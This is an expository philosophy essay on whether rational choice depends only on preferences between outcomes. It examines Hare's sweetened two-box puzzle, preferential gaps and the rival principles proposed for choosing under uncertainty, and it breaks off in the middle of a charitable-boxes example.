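# Must rational choice follow from preferences between outcomes alone?

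## Preferences, gaps in preference, and the two-box case

Decision theory studies how a person should choose, given what she wants and believes. It usually starts with her preferences between outcomes and her sense of how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, then applies a rule to reach a choice. The standard rule requires a ranking of outcomes without gaps, but real people's rankings seem to have many. Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) set out a puzzle that has led philosophers to ask what someone with gaps in her ranking should do when she is also unsure what her options will bring.

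Two closed boxes hold two prizes, and a person has no preference between the prizes. One box also holds a dollar. She doesn't know which prize is in which box. Some philosophers think she must take the box with the dollar, either because the dollar is a reason to take it and she has no reason to favor the other, or because it offers better chances. Others think she is rationally required only to act on her preferences between outcomes, and she knows she will have none to act on here. The disagreement is therefore also about whether rational choice depends only on preferences between outcomes.

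### Preference, indifference and a third attitude

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody uses a week's skiing in the Alps (A) and a week on a beach (B) as the two prizes in the puzzle. A woman choosing between them prefers A to B if she ranks A above B all things considered, after weighing snow, sun, company and everything else she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another.

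A preference in this sense, which is the one relevant to the two-box puzzle, is a state of mind distinct from a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and drop the mental part. On such a definition, it is hard to see how anyone could lack a preference for long, since she will eventually pick something. Lederman says in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that it is natural to think of psychological preferences as incomplete, but not natural to think this of preferences read off from behaviour.

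X ≽ Y means "she finds X at least as preferable as Y". She prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X doesn't. She is indifferent when both hold, so that the two are exactly level. When neither holds, she has what Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call a preferential gap. Preferences with at least one gap are incomplete. Ordinary speech blurs indifference and preferential gaps, because people say "I'm indifferent" or "it's a toss-up" for both.

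Adding a dollar to one option can distinguish indifference from a gap in preference. Let A+ and B+ be the ski and beach holidays with a dollar added. The woman prefers A+ to A, if only slightly, because it is the same holiday plus a dollar. If she is indifferent between A and B, they rank equally, so she must also prefer A+ to B, and one dollar would be enough to make her choose skiing. If she is instead just as undecided between A+ and B as she was between A and B, she has a gap in preference and was not indifferent.

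Ruth Chang named this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument, but the reasoning is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the version about preferences from a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, through a 1958 paper in which Duncan Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa, to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied the same reasoning to value. In his example, a person could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

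Hare calls the attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". In the holiday case, the woman has gaps between A and B, between A+ and B, and between A and B+, yet she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. The sweetening has to be mild because a gap is not a refusal to compare, and a large enough improvement will usually close it. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes a collector, Mira, who is stuck when offered four matchsticks for two of her marbles, and still stuck when offered five. She would immediately accept a hundred marbles for one matchstick, so she has gaps only over a certain range of trades.

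The test relies on a principle Doody calls Sensitivity to Sweetening, which says that if someone is indifferent between two options and prefers a third to one of them, she should also prefer it to the other. Someone could reject the principle and still describe the woman as indifferent, but then her indifference would not be transitive, because she would be indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, while preferring A+ to A. Doody treats the principle as part of what indifference means, which seems better, because if adding a free dollar to one option doesn't make her prefer it, she has a gap in her preferences rather than indifference.

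### Why expected utility theory gives no advice

So far the woman has known what each choice would bring. Suppose instead that a travel agent offers her a draw. A fair coin has already landed, and she goes skiing if it shows heads and to the beach if it shows tails. A state is a way the world might be that her choice does not affect. Heads and tails are the two states here, since her choice cannot change how the coin landed. An example from Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* shows why the choice must not affect the state. Somebody hears an air-raid siren and reasons that he will either die in the raid or survive it, and that in both cases he would rather not have sat in an uncomfortable shelter. The reasoning fails because sheltering changes how likely he is to die, so "I die" and "I survive" are not states.

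An outcome is everything she cares about in how things turn out, given an option and a state. If she cared whether she had won her holiday on heads or tails, "skiing, won on heads" and "skiing, won on tails" would be different outcomes and need different letters. As Doody points out, if we write A for both, we have already assumed that she doesn't care about the coin in itself.

A prospect lists an option's possible outcomes and their probabilities, but not which state yields which outcome. The agent's draw has the prospect (A with probability ½, B with probability ½). A second draw that gave skiing on tails and the beach on heads would have the same prospect, although the two draws yield different holidays whichever way the coin has landed.

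Standard decision theory evaluates an option by its expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, a higher number for a preferred outcome and the same number for two outcomes between which the person is indifferent. The expected utility of an option is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its outcome's probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

For the draw this comes to ½u(A) + ½u(B). The rational choice is the option with the highest total.

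The procedure fails at its first step when there is a gap in preference. If u(A) is larger than u(B), the function represents the woman as preferring to ski. If u(B) is larger, it represents her as preferring the beach, and if the two are equal, as indifferent. Letting equal numbers stand for gaps as well does not help. Her gap between A and B would then require u(A) = u(B), and her gap between A+ and B would require u(A+) = u(B). It would follow that u(A+) = u(A), but her preference for the extra dollar requires u(A+) to be greater than u(A). So no utility function represents her preferences. Without one, she has no expected utilities to compare, and the theory does not determine what she should do.

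Its defenders can add that she shouldn't have gaps in her preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its classic form, included an axiom called Completeness, which rules out such gaps. Axioms like this make it possible to derive a utility function from preferences. The economist Robert Aumann dropped Completeness in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that he showed there are still functions that respect every preference the person does have, ranking A+ above A and B+ above B. But there will be many such functions, and they will rank A and B differently. They can be used to build new rules of choice, including Hare's own rule, prospectism, but no single one can represent her preferences.

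### Whether gaps are rational

Bales and colleagues argue that a person can have gaps in their preferences without being muddled. If gaps came only from muddled thinking, the right advice might be to clear up the muddle. In their main example, your mother is gardening in a valley where a flood is coming, and your father is picking mushrooms in the foothills, in the path of an avalanche. You can reach only one of them, you love them both, and you have no preference as to which of them lives. The government offers free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims but not to the relatives of avalanche victims. If your mother died, you would rather have the counselling than not, so saving your father with counselling is a better outcome than saving him without it. If the two rescues were otherwise equally good, the counselling would break the tie and you would have to save your father,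 but hardly anyone thinks you would. The natural conclusion is that the two rescues were not equally good to begin with, even though you preferred neither, and that this is not irrational.

Gaps in preference can arise in trivial choices as well as tragic ones. Bales and colleagues describe a choice between bowling and a picnic in which the tram fare to the picnic turns out to have risen by ten cents. A person may well prefer the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one and still have no preference between bowling and either picnic. It would be odd to call her irrational for not choosing bowling when she learns of the higher fare.

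They add an argument from the limits of human minds. Our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and Completeness requires us to rank them all and keep the ranking coherent, which no finite mind can do. If we ought to do only what we can do, we are not obliged to have complete preferences. This argument is sound, but it establishes less than the examples do, because it only excuses a person from ranking outcomes she has never considered. The woman with the two holidays has considered both at length, and it takes an example like the flood and the avalanche to persuade anyone that her gap in preference may remain however much she thinks about it.

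Doubts about Completeness go back to the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called it "very dubious" whether the idealization was appropriate. Aumann thought the axiom "perhaps the most questionable" of all, even as a standard for ideally rational people. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl quote both remarks in *Consequences of comparability* (2021), but they conclude that nobody, rational or not, has ever had a preferential gap. They argue from the grammar of comparison. To prefer tea to coffee, they say, is just to like tea more than coffee, which is how Finnish speakers ordinarily put it. They also hold that if two things can be ranked for some quality at all, either one has more of it or they have it equally. So if the woman likes neither holiday more than the other, she likes them equally and is indifferent. On their view, what feels to her like a gap is a preference or an exact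 tie that she hasn't detected.

The link between preferring and liking more is hard to fault. The argument depends mainly on the rule about comparatives, and Dorr and colleagues acknowledge that most philosophers who have considered that rule reject it. Anyone convinced by the flood and avalanche examples will take the case as another counterexample to the rule. Dorr and colleagues also say that almost everybody else would reject their conclusion about preference.

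Other critics accept that people have gaps in their preferences but think they shouldn't. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson argues that rationality requires Completeness because someone who violates it can trade her way to a sure loss. In *Share the Sugar* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use lotteries that affect several people's lives to argue that no two outcomes are incomparable in value. Their claim is about which outcomes are better, and not directly about what anyone prefers. Francis and Gustafsson think it "far from clear" that incomplete preferences are permissible, but they grant this for the sake of argument when they discuss the boxes. Most of that debate is likewise about how a rational person should choose if she can have gaps.

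### The two boxes

In Hare's original version, which Bales and colleagues quote, someone shows you two items, a dollar, a coin and two opaque boxes. He puts one item in each box, tossing the coin to decide which goes where, but you don't see the result. Then you see him add the dollar to one of the boxes. You may take either box.

The items are vouchers for the two holidays. The box with the dollar is the sweetened box, and the other is the plain box. The sweetened box holds the ski voucher if the coin landed heads and the beach voucher if it landed tails.

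| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | A+ (skiing and a dollar) | B+ (beach and a dollar) |
| Plain box | B (beach) | A (skiing) |

The woman's gaps in preference are insensitive to mild sweetening. So if the coin landed heads, she has no preference between the sweetened box's contents (A+) and the plain box's (B). If it landed tails, she has no preference between B+ and A. She can work this out before she chooses, without looking inside either box.

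The puzzle would disappear if she were simply indifferent between A and B. She would then prefer A+ to B and B+ to A, so the sweetened box would give her the outcome she prefers however the coin landed. Even a philosopher who thinks that rationality consists wholly in acting on preferences between outcomes would tell her to take it, as would one who appeals to reasons or chances.

A definite preference for one of the holidays would settle the matter too, at least for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. Say she values skiing at 120, the beach at 100 and the dollar at 1. The sweetened box is worth 121 on heads and 101 on tails, an average of 111. The plain box is worth 100 on heads and 120 on tails, an average of 110. She would be sorry to have taken the sweetened box if the coin turned out to have landed tails, but it is the better bet, and it stays the better bet whatever numbers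 she puts on the holidays. The difference between the two expected utilities is

½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)],

and both brackets are positive because she likes dollars.

The same calculation applies to the person Dorr and colleagues have in mind, who has a complete ranking but can't tell what it is. She can treat her ranking as one more thing she is unsure about. The sweetened box has the higher expected utility under every hypothesis about her ranking, so she can take the dollar without finding out which hypothesis is true.

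The dispute is therefore about someone who really has a gap in her preferences, because for her the two ways of reading the table give different results. In each column, the sweetened box gives her nothing she prefers to what the plain box would have given her. Across the rows, the sweetened box offers an even chance of each holiday with a dollar added, and the plain box offers the same chance without the dollar. Nobody in the debate doubts that she may take the sweetened box, but they disagree about whether she may take the plain one.

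## The argument from acting on preferences: either box is permitted

Suppose the woman takes the plain box. She knew beforehand that she would have no preference between what she got and what she left behind, so it isn't easy to say what she did wrong.

Hare turned this thought into an argument. He gave two arguments for letting her take either box, though he ended up leaning the other way. One appeals to deference: she may adopt the attitude she knows she would have if she could see inside. The other appeals directly to her lack of a preference. In steps, it goes like this:

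1. Rationality is a matter of acting on one's preferences between outcomes.
2. The woman knows that, however the coin landed, she does not prefer what the sweetened box would give her to what the plain box would give her.
3. So in taking the plain box she does not fail to act on any such preference.
4. So it is not irrational for her to take the plain box.

Step 2 only describes the case, so the argument depends mainly on the opening premise. That premise is appealing because of a familiar view that rationality concerns only how well people pursue the ends they already have. Someone who calls the woman irrational seems to be judging her by a standard other than her own preferences about how things turn out.

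Hare called the general principle behind the argument Recognition. As Lederman restates it, someone may rationally take either of two options if, in every state, she would have no preference between what they yield. Tarsney and colleagues put the key idea in terms of value instead of choice. In their version, one gamble is not better than another if, in every state, its prize is not at least as good as the other's. Both versions compare only what the options would yield in the same state.

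### What the opening premise has to mean

"Rationality is a matter of acting on one's preferences" could be a modest claim or an exclusive one. The modest claim is that it is irrational for someone to take one option if she knows that she prefers what the other will yield. The exclusive claim adds that a choice is irrational only if it goes against the chooser's preferences between outcomes.

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects the modest claim. Prospectism, the rule on which the woman should take the dollar, is consistent with it, because an option that she prefers in every state has the higher expected utility however one fills the gaps in her ranking. But the modest claim does not settle what she should do when she has no preference. A driver who must stop at every red light is not free to drive on at every green one, since there may be a child in the road. In the same way, a woman who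 must act on her known preferences may also have to follow the balance of her reasons, or take the better chances, when she has no such preference. The conclusion that she may take the plain box follows only from the exclusive claim, which her critics deny.

The exclusive claim is false if only preferences for a known outcome count. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, uses a version of a case by Frank Jackson in which you have to choose a pill for a very sick child. Pill A will cure her but will probably give her a mild headache. One of pills B and C will cure her with no side effects and the other will kill her, but you have no idea which is which. You don't know that you will prefer the outcome of pill A to that of pill B, and there is an even chance that you won't, but you must still give her pill A.

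Someone who holds the exclusive claim can explain this. In half of the states, pill A saves a child whom pill B would kill, and your preference in those states is far stronger than your preference for avoiding a headache in the other half. So the claim should be that rationality depends on preferences between outcomes, the strength of those preferences, and the likelihood of each state. In the two-box case, you have no preference in either state, so there is nothing to weigh.

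Even this isn't enough, because it leaves open which outcomes she should compare. Among the four outcomes in her table, the woman prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. A philosopher who tells her to take the dollar can point to those preferences, add that the coin is fair, and claim to rely only on preferences between outcomes and on the outcomes' probabilities. To block this argument, the defender of the plain box has to say that only comparisons within a state count.

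There is a good reason to say so. The two boxes never hold the same holiday, so nothing the woman can do will exchange A for A+. She does prefer A+ to A, but she never faces a choice between them. Her critics will answer that when she doesn't know which column she is in, she has to judge each box by everything it might contain. The argument from acting on preferences cannot settle this, because it assumes that the boxes should be compared within each state. Two longer defences of the plain box try to support that assumption.

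### Extending dominance to gaps

Bales and colleagues start from a principle that almost nobody disputes, which they take from Robert Nozick. One option weakly dominates another if in every state the person either prefers its outcome or is indifferent, and in at least one state she prefers it. If an option weakly dominates another, she should take it. (The states must be ones that her choice doesn't affect, as before.) Then they describe a choice with a gap in it:

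| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A+ | A+ |
| Option 2 | A | B |

In the holiday example, option 1 gives the woman skiing and a dollar (A+) in both states. Option 2 gives her skiing without the dollar in state X and the beach (B) in state Y. Weak dominance doesn't apply, because in state Y she neither prefers A+ to B nor is indifferent between them. Bales and colleagues still think it clear that she must take option 1, because it is better in state X and not worse in state Y.

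They explain this verdict by replacing "preferred or equally preferable" with "not worse". They call an option competitive if there is no state in which she would prefer the outcome of an alternative. Option 1 is competitive, but Option 2 is not, because in state X she would prefer A+ to A. Under their stronger principle, Strong Competitiveness, she must take a competitive option if some options are competitive and others are not. They think this rests on a simpler and more compelling principle, the Never Worse Principle, under which a competitive option is always permissible. Both boxes are competitive in the two-box case, so she may take either.

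The principle is also called the "Never Worse Principle", a name from Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019). Bales and colleagues call it "Competitiveness", and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who rejects it, calls it "complementary dominance". Recognition is much the same idea applied to a pair of options. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a close variant, Statewise Maximality, which says that a person may lack a preference for one gamble over another if there is no state in which she would prefer the first gamble's outcome. The variants differ only on the view that a person may choose against a preference that rationality requires her to have.

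The dollar still has value on this view. Bales and colleagues compare the two boxes with a single closed box that holds one of the two prizes, again chosen by a coin toss. The woman can take the box alone or the box and a dollar. If it holds the ski voucher, she is choosing between A+ and A, and if it holds the beach voucher, between B+ and B. Either way she prefers to have the dollar, so she must take it. With two boxes, taking the dollar always means getting a different holiday from the one she would otherwise get. Bales and colleagues find it very plausible that a rational person may treat the two decisions differently.

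They also draw on Amartya Sen's advice to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Sen recommended aiming for an outcome that is no worse than any alternative, because when preferences have gaps, there may be no outcome that is at least as good as every alternative. A woman who sees skiing and a dollar in one open box and the beach in another faces such a gap, so she may take whichever she likes. The Never Worse Principle extends Sen's advice to choices under uncertainty.

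The stronger principle is much less secure than the related one. Doody objects that it requires the woman to take an option if there is the slightest chance that the option will turn out slightly better, even if she is almost certain that there will be a gap. Suppose state X in the table above has a probability of one in a million. The woman may choose the beach over skiing and a dollar when both are certain, but the stronger principle implausibly forbids her to choose option 2, which is almost certain to give her the beach. The principle also leads to circular preferences when there are more than two options.

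Giving it up weakens the case for the Never Worse Principle. The example with states X and Y was meant to show that option 1 is required, and only the stronger principle explains that. As Doody notes, neither principle follows from the other. The stronger one doesn't help someone choose among options that are all competitive, as the woman's two boxes are.

### Is a gap enough like a tie?

The Never Worse Principle can still draw support from an analogy with dominance. Doody agrees that an option is surely permissible if in every state its outcome is at least as preferable as that of every alternative. For a person with no gaps in their preferences, this is equivalent to the Never Worse Principle, because any outcome that isn't worse is at least as preferable. One might expect the principle to hold for someone with gaps too.

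Doody replies that the argument for the uncontroversial principle depends on indifference, and that a gap is not indifference. The argument concerns an option that is at least as preferable as its rivals in every state. If no rival matches this, the option weakly dominates them all, so she ought to take it and therefore may. If a rival does match it, she is indifferent between the two outcomes in every state. The two options then always have the same utility for her, so there are no rational grounds for permitting one and forbidding the other.

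The last step fails for the two boxes. Someone indifferent between A+ and B will rank them alike against any third outcome, so she could replace B with A+ in her table and lose nothing that matters. The woman with a gap can't do this, because she prefers A+ to A but doesn't prefer B to A. Although neither box will give her something worse than the other, the boxes aren't interchangeable, and there may be another reason to choose one of them. Doody suggests that perhaps she should take the one with the better prospects.

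This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that the Never Worse Principle is false, and Doody doesn't say that it does. Doody goes on to defend a weaker principle about options that are never worse and sometimes better. A supporter could also justify the uncontroversial principle by saying that an option is permissible if, whichever state is actual, the chooser has no preference that counts against it. This justification works equally well for ties and gaps, and it explains why she may take either of two open boxes. But it is just the exclusive claim restricted to comparisons within a state. Anyone who accepts that claim can reach the Never Worse Principle without dominance, while a critic of the claim can reply that dominance works for ties because tied outcomes are interchangeable. So the appeal to dominance adds little independent support.

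Lederman adds a newer argument, aimed at Recognition, about Mira and her marbles and matchsticks. Each extra marble matters to Mira as much as the last, the same is true of matchsticks, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. A gamble that involves only one of the two should therefore be worth its average yield to her. Lederman offers her these:

| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) |
|---|---|---|
| Marble gamble | loses 2 marbles | wins 4 marbles |
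| Matchstick gamble | loses 4 matchsticks | wins 4 matchsticks |

The marble gamble yields one marble on average, and the matchstick gamble yields nothing on average. Mira likes free marbles, so she should prefer the marble gamble. But compared with the matchstick gamble, it would leave her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads, and four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks on tails. She has no preference about either trade, so according to Recognition, she may take the matchstick gamble.

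A defender of Recognition can agree with Lederman about the value of each gamble taken alone. When Mira compares the matchstick gamble with keeping what she has, she compares only amounts of matchsticks, and she has no gaps among those. She has to compare marbles with matchsticks only when she compares the two gambles with each other. The defender would have to say that Mira can be indifferent between the marble gamble and a free marble, be indifferent between the matchstick gamble and nothing, and prefer a free marble to nothing, yet not have to prefer the marble gamble to the matchstick gamble. That means giving up a form of transitivity, which is a serious drawback. Lederman counts the case as a powerful argument against Recognition.

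### Expected value as a means to value

Schoenfield argues, without appealing to dominance, that taking either box is permitted. She notes that intuitions about these cases and principles conflict, and asks instead what a theory of choice under uncertainty is for. Her argument is about value. She assumes that some outcomes are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, and that two outcomes can be "on a par", Ruth Chang's term. Parity in value corresponds to a gap in preference. Schoenfield says that readers who think rational choice depends on preferences can replace "of greater value" with "preferred".

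Her principle, LINK, has two parts and applies when only considerations of value are relevant:

- If you are rationally certain that one option will bring about greater value than the other, you must choose it.
- If you are rationally certain that neither option will bring about greater value than the other, you don't have to choose either one in particular.

LINK is named for the connection between what a person knows about value and what she should do. Schoenfield defends it by arguing that nobody should care about expected value for its own sake, and she says that a theory which breaks LINK has "an expected-value fetish". People want good outcomes, and they calculate expected value because they often can't tell which option will have the best one. If you knew that one option would turn out better but followed a theory that required the other, you would be giving up what you care about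 for the sake of a calculation. Schoenfield thinks a theory would be just as misguided if it required an option that you know won't turn out better. Suppose you know that neither spinach nor kale would make you healthier than the other. A doctor who still told you to eat spinach would be going beyond her job, which is to look after your health.

She applies the principle to a choice between two charities. You have come into a large sum of money that could pay for either fifty extra meals a day for homeless people or an arts program in a poor school, and you know that the two results would be on a par. You have to deliver the money in cash, and you are out in the country without a phone. One charity's office is to the east and the other to the west, but you can't remember which is which, and you think the two arrangements equally likely. As you get into your car, you see a man walking east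 with a heavy suitcase on a hot day. He would probably manage without you, but you could give him a lift if you drove east.

Under LINK, you may drive either way. If the meals program is in the east, you are choosing between the meals program with a lift for the traveller and the arts program without one, and the lift is too small a benefit to make either option better than the other. The same is true if the arts program is in the east. Yet Schoenfield finds that every rule philosophers had endorsed for such cases would require you to drive east. As with the dollar, the lift gives driving east the higher expected value on every complete ranking. Schoenfield objects that this extra expected value doesn't correspond to anything you will gain, since you know that going east won't have a better result than going west.

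Many people will still feel that you should give the man a lift. Schoenfield offers two ways to explain this feeling without making the lift a requirement. Perhaps driving west shows a poor character, or driving east has more moral worth, even though both are permissible. Or perhaps the feeling comes from ordinary life, where we are rarely certain that two outcomes are on a par. If they might be equal, or one might be better, then on a sensible theory that respects LINK you should take the sweetened option.

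The explanation from character doesn't apply well to the two boxes, because the woman who leaves the dollar isn't neglecting anybody. The explanation from ordinary life applies, but gives her only a narrow permission to leave the dollar. If she suspects even slightly that she has an exact tie or an undetected preference, rather than a gap, she has a reason to take the sweetened box and no reason not to.

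The first part of LINK is close to the modest claim that known preferences bind choice. It is hard to reject, although one version of expected utility theory violates it in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor. The second part decides the two-box case, and the kale and spinach example supports it less than it seems to. In that example, nothing is hidden or added. To match the boxes, the vegetables would have to be good for different aspects of your health, so that a small extra benefit wouldn't decide between them. They would also have to be in closed bags, one of which also contained a vitamin tablet. If a doctor told you to take the bag with the tablet, she would hardly seem to be overstepping her role.

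Schoenfield also says that without LINK, a theory of expected value can't guide people with limited information. Doody points out that this isn't literally true, because prospectism violates LINK and still implies which box the woman should take. The question is whether that implication is correct.

Francis and Gustafsson turn the charge of fetishism back on their opponents. They agree that rational choice should serve our preferences about final outcomes, but they think what matters is whatever makes us prefer one outcome to another, such as pay or fulfilment in a career. They call it an "overall-ranking fetish" to care about which outcome ranks higher overall, apart from those considerations. The woman cares about snow, sun and money, and the sweetened box offers her the same chances of snow and sun as the plain box, plus a dollar.

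## The argument from reasons: take the box with the dollar

If the boxes were open, and the woman saw skiing and a dollar in one and the beach in the other, the snow and the dollar would be reasons to take the first box, and the sun would be a reason to take the second. When the boxes are closed, she can't choose either one for the snow or the sun, because she doesn't know which voucher is in which box. She can still choose the box with the dollar for the dollar.

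Hare's first argument for taking the dollar rests on this difference. Bales and colleagues set it out in steps, which for the woman come to this:

1. If you have a reason to choose X rather than Y, and no reason to choose Y rather than X, you ought to choose X.
2. The woman has a reason to take the sweetened box rather than the plain box, namely that she will get a dollar.
3. She has no reason to take the plain box rather than the sweetened box.
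4. So she ought to take the sweetened box.

It doesn't matter that a dollar is a small reason, because if step 3 is right, there is no bigger reason to outweigh it. The opening premise is hard to deny, and even Bales and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, say they won't dispute it.

Hare later applied the same reasoning to a case where more than a dollar was at stake, in *The Limits of Kindness* (2013). A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the case. You can row left and save someone in three hours, or row right and save someone else in two and a half. If you knew that Andy was on the right and Ben on the left, you might have no preference between saving Andy in two and a half hours and saving Ben in three. But you don't know who is where, and each is equally likely to be on either side. So you have some reason to take the shorter route and no reason to take the longer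 one. Anyone who thinks the woman may leave the dollar has to say, for the same reasons, that you may row left, which is harder to accept.

Hare does not treat the argument as conclusive. According to the review, he calls the choice between his two rules, prospectism and deferentialism, "a difficult, open problem". He describes the puzzle on his website as giving decision theorists "a fork in the road".

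### Explaining the choice afterwards

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody brings out the appeal of Hare's argument by imagining that the woman will be asked to explain her choice. If she takes the sweetened box, she can say she knew that it came with a dollar and the other didn't. If she takes the plain box, it is hard to think of anything she could say. She had a chance of getting the beach, but the sweetened box gave her the same chance. She was sure to get a holiday with something special about it, and one no worse than the holiday she left behind, but both were true of the sweetened box as well. The boxes in Doody's version differ in size, so she could say that she wanted a prize from a regular-sized box, but she doesn't care what size of box her holiday comes from.

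The Never Worse Principle relies on the fact that the plain box will not turn out worse. Hare says something similar about this fact. As Doody reports the argument from Hare's book, it gives her no reason to take the plain box, because the sweetened box won't turn out worse either, and it doesn't take away her reason for wanting the dollar.

The test fits a view on which being rational means behaving in a way that makes sense from one's own point of view. On this view, a person may take an option only if something can be said for it, except when nothing can be said for any option. If neither box had a dollar in it, the woman couldn't explain taking the left one rather than the right one, but nobody thinks she would be irrational to take one. Doody does not end up defending Hare's rule, but sees a difficulty for its opponents. Everyone in the debate wants to say that rationality requires us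 to do what we have most reason to do, and Doody doubts that anyone can say this and still resist Hare's argument.

The woman who took the plain box could still reply, "To get that dollar I would have had to swap this holiday for the other one, and I had no preference for that swap, whichever way round it was." Her reply casts doubt on whether the dollar was a reason for taking the sweetened box. It doesn't give a reason for taking the plain one, and she could have said much the same about the plain box if she had turned it down. But if the dollar wasn't a reason, the step to resist is the second, which is the one Bales and colleagues attack.

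### Reasons there are and reasons she has

There is a simpler objection to address before their attack. Suppose the coin in fact landed heads, so the plain box holds the beach voucher. Then the sun is a reason to take the plain box, and step 3 looks false.

Doody agrees that there is such a reason but denies that the woman has it, because she doesn't know which holiday is in the box and so can't cite the sun in explaining her choice. In an example from Parfit (2001), someone is about to jump into a canal and hasn't noticed that it is frozen. The ice is a reason not to jump, but it can't motivate him because he doesn't know about it. (Parfit would say that the jumper has this reason, while writers in the debate about the boxes usually say that there is a reason but he doesn't have it.) Jumping would be a bad mistake but not an irrational one. Hare's argument is about what is rational for the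 woman, so he counts only the considerations she is aware of.

Unlike the man at the canal, however, she knows that there is something very good about the holiday in the plain box, though not what it is. Schoenfield uses this kind of knowledge in her reply to Hare. She takes his principle to be that if all your reasons for doing B are also reasons for doing A, and you have a further reason for doing A, then you have most reason to do A. In her case of the two charities, you can offer a man a lift only if you drive east. Schoenfield argues that whether all your reasons for driving west are also reasons for driving east depends on how we tell reasons apart. If your reason for driving west is that you could help the meals program or the arts program, it is equally a reason for driving east, but this isn't so if your reason is that you could help whichever program is in the west.

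On this second description of her reasons, the woman has a reason to take the plain box, namely whatever is special about the holiday inside it, and a matching reason to take the sweetened box. If the two reasons balance exactly, the dollar decides the matter, but if they are related as the sun and snow holidays are, it doesn't. We would usually test for an exact balance by adding a dollar to one side and seeing whether that settled the choice, but whether it does is what is in dispute here. Redescribing the reasons therefore doesn't refute Hare, because the two sides can still disagree about whether two closed boxes without a dollar would be exactly equal for her.

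It is more plausible that they would be. When she was torn between the open boxes, she could say what attracted her to each. She knows the same things about the holiday in each closed box, so she has nothing to be torn between.

Schoenfield's second objection is that reasons don't simply add up. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy described cases in which gaining a new reason to do something weakens one's existing reasons for doing it. Someone could then have an extra reason for A and still not have most reason to do A. Such cases probably exist, but the boxes aren't among them. The dollar doesn't make the skiing or the beach any less attractive, since the woman prefers each holiday with the dollar to the same holiday without it.

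Schoenfield also thinks we should expect that extra reasons won't be decisive when two outcomes are on a par, because small improvements don't settle such choices. In one of her examples, borrowed from Ruth Chang, adding a little sugar to the tea doesn't settle a choice between tea and coffee. But the person choosing knows which cup is which, and the taste of coffee is a reason to choose the coffee but not a reason to choose the tea. Hare's principle doesn't apply to that choice, so the example doesn't count against it.

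### What makes the dollar a reason for one box over the other

Bales and colleagues ask what it means for a fact to be a reason for one option over another. They suggest that there must be some state in which the fact would hold if you took the first option but not if you took the second, and that it must be better for the fact to hold than not. By "better" they mean that you prefer it, which can be understood in two ways.

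It could mean that you prefer any outcome in which the fact obtains to any outcome in which it doesn't. On this reading, the dollar is no reason to take the sweetened box, because the woman doesn't prefer skiing and a dollar to the beach alone. Step 2 is then false and the argument fails. But this reading leaves people with far too few reasons. When the boxes are open, the sun would not be a reason to choose the beach and the snow would not be a reason to ski, since she prefers neither to the other. She would have no reasons for either option, even though the choice is hard because she has good reasons for both. Hare can fairly refuse to use the word "reason" this way.

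Alternatively, it could mean that you prefer the fact to obtain other things being equal. The woman certainly prefers having a dollar in that sense, so step 2 is true. Bales and colleagues object that step 1 can't safely rely on reasons this weak. She knows that other things are not equal, because she will get the dollar only by giving up the other holiday, which she values greatly. They think it is implausible, or at best question-begging, to assume that the dollar ought to decide the matter anyway.

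She will give up a holiday of great value whichever box she takes, though. She has no idea which loss would be greater, so it is odd to count the loss only against the box with the dollar.

The definition also needs a repair before Hare can use it. Its first condition has to hold in only *some* state. If the coin landed heads, the plain box would take her to the beach and the sweetened box would not, so the sun is a reason for the plain box over the sweetened one. If the coin landed tails, the reverse is true, so the sun is also a reason for the sweetened box. By this definition, she has reasons on both sides, and step 3 is false. Hare needs to say instead that a fact is a reason for one option over another only if the first option makes it more likely. The sun is then not a reason for either box, because she has an even chance of it with both. The dollar is still a reason for the sweetened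 box, because she is sure to get it with that box and sure not to get it with the other.

The argument works by comparing her chances of getting each good thing, one at a time. Bales and colleagues describe a case where this seems to lead to the wrong choice.

### Two Charitable Boxes

Your house has burnt down with everything in it, and a charity offers you a gift voucher for one of two clothes shops. One shop sells suits. You don't need a suit for work, but wearing one to the monthly management meeting might help you get promoted. The other sells casual clothes, which would be comfortable at home and save you from wearing a suit to the beach. You have a preferential gap between the two vouchers.

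The charity put one voucher in each of two boxes, using a coin toss that you didn't see. It added a dollar to the right box. If the coin landed heads, the charity also added a suit to each box.

| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit-shop voucher, a suit and a dollar | Casual voucher and a dollar |
| Left box | Casual voucher and a suit | Suit-shop voucher |

With either voucher, you prefer the suit and the dollar to the suit alone, the suit to the dollar, and the dollar to nothing extra. You have gaps between outcomes with different vouchers, except that you very strongly prefer the casual voucher with a suit to anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. That combination would let you be comfortable most of the time and still impress your bosses once a month.

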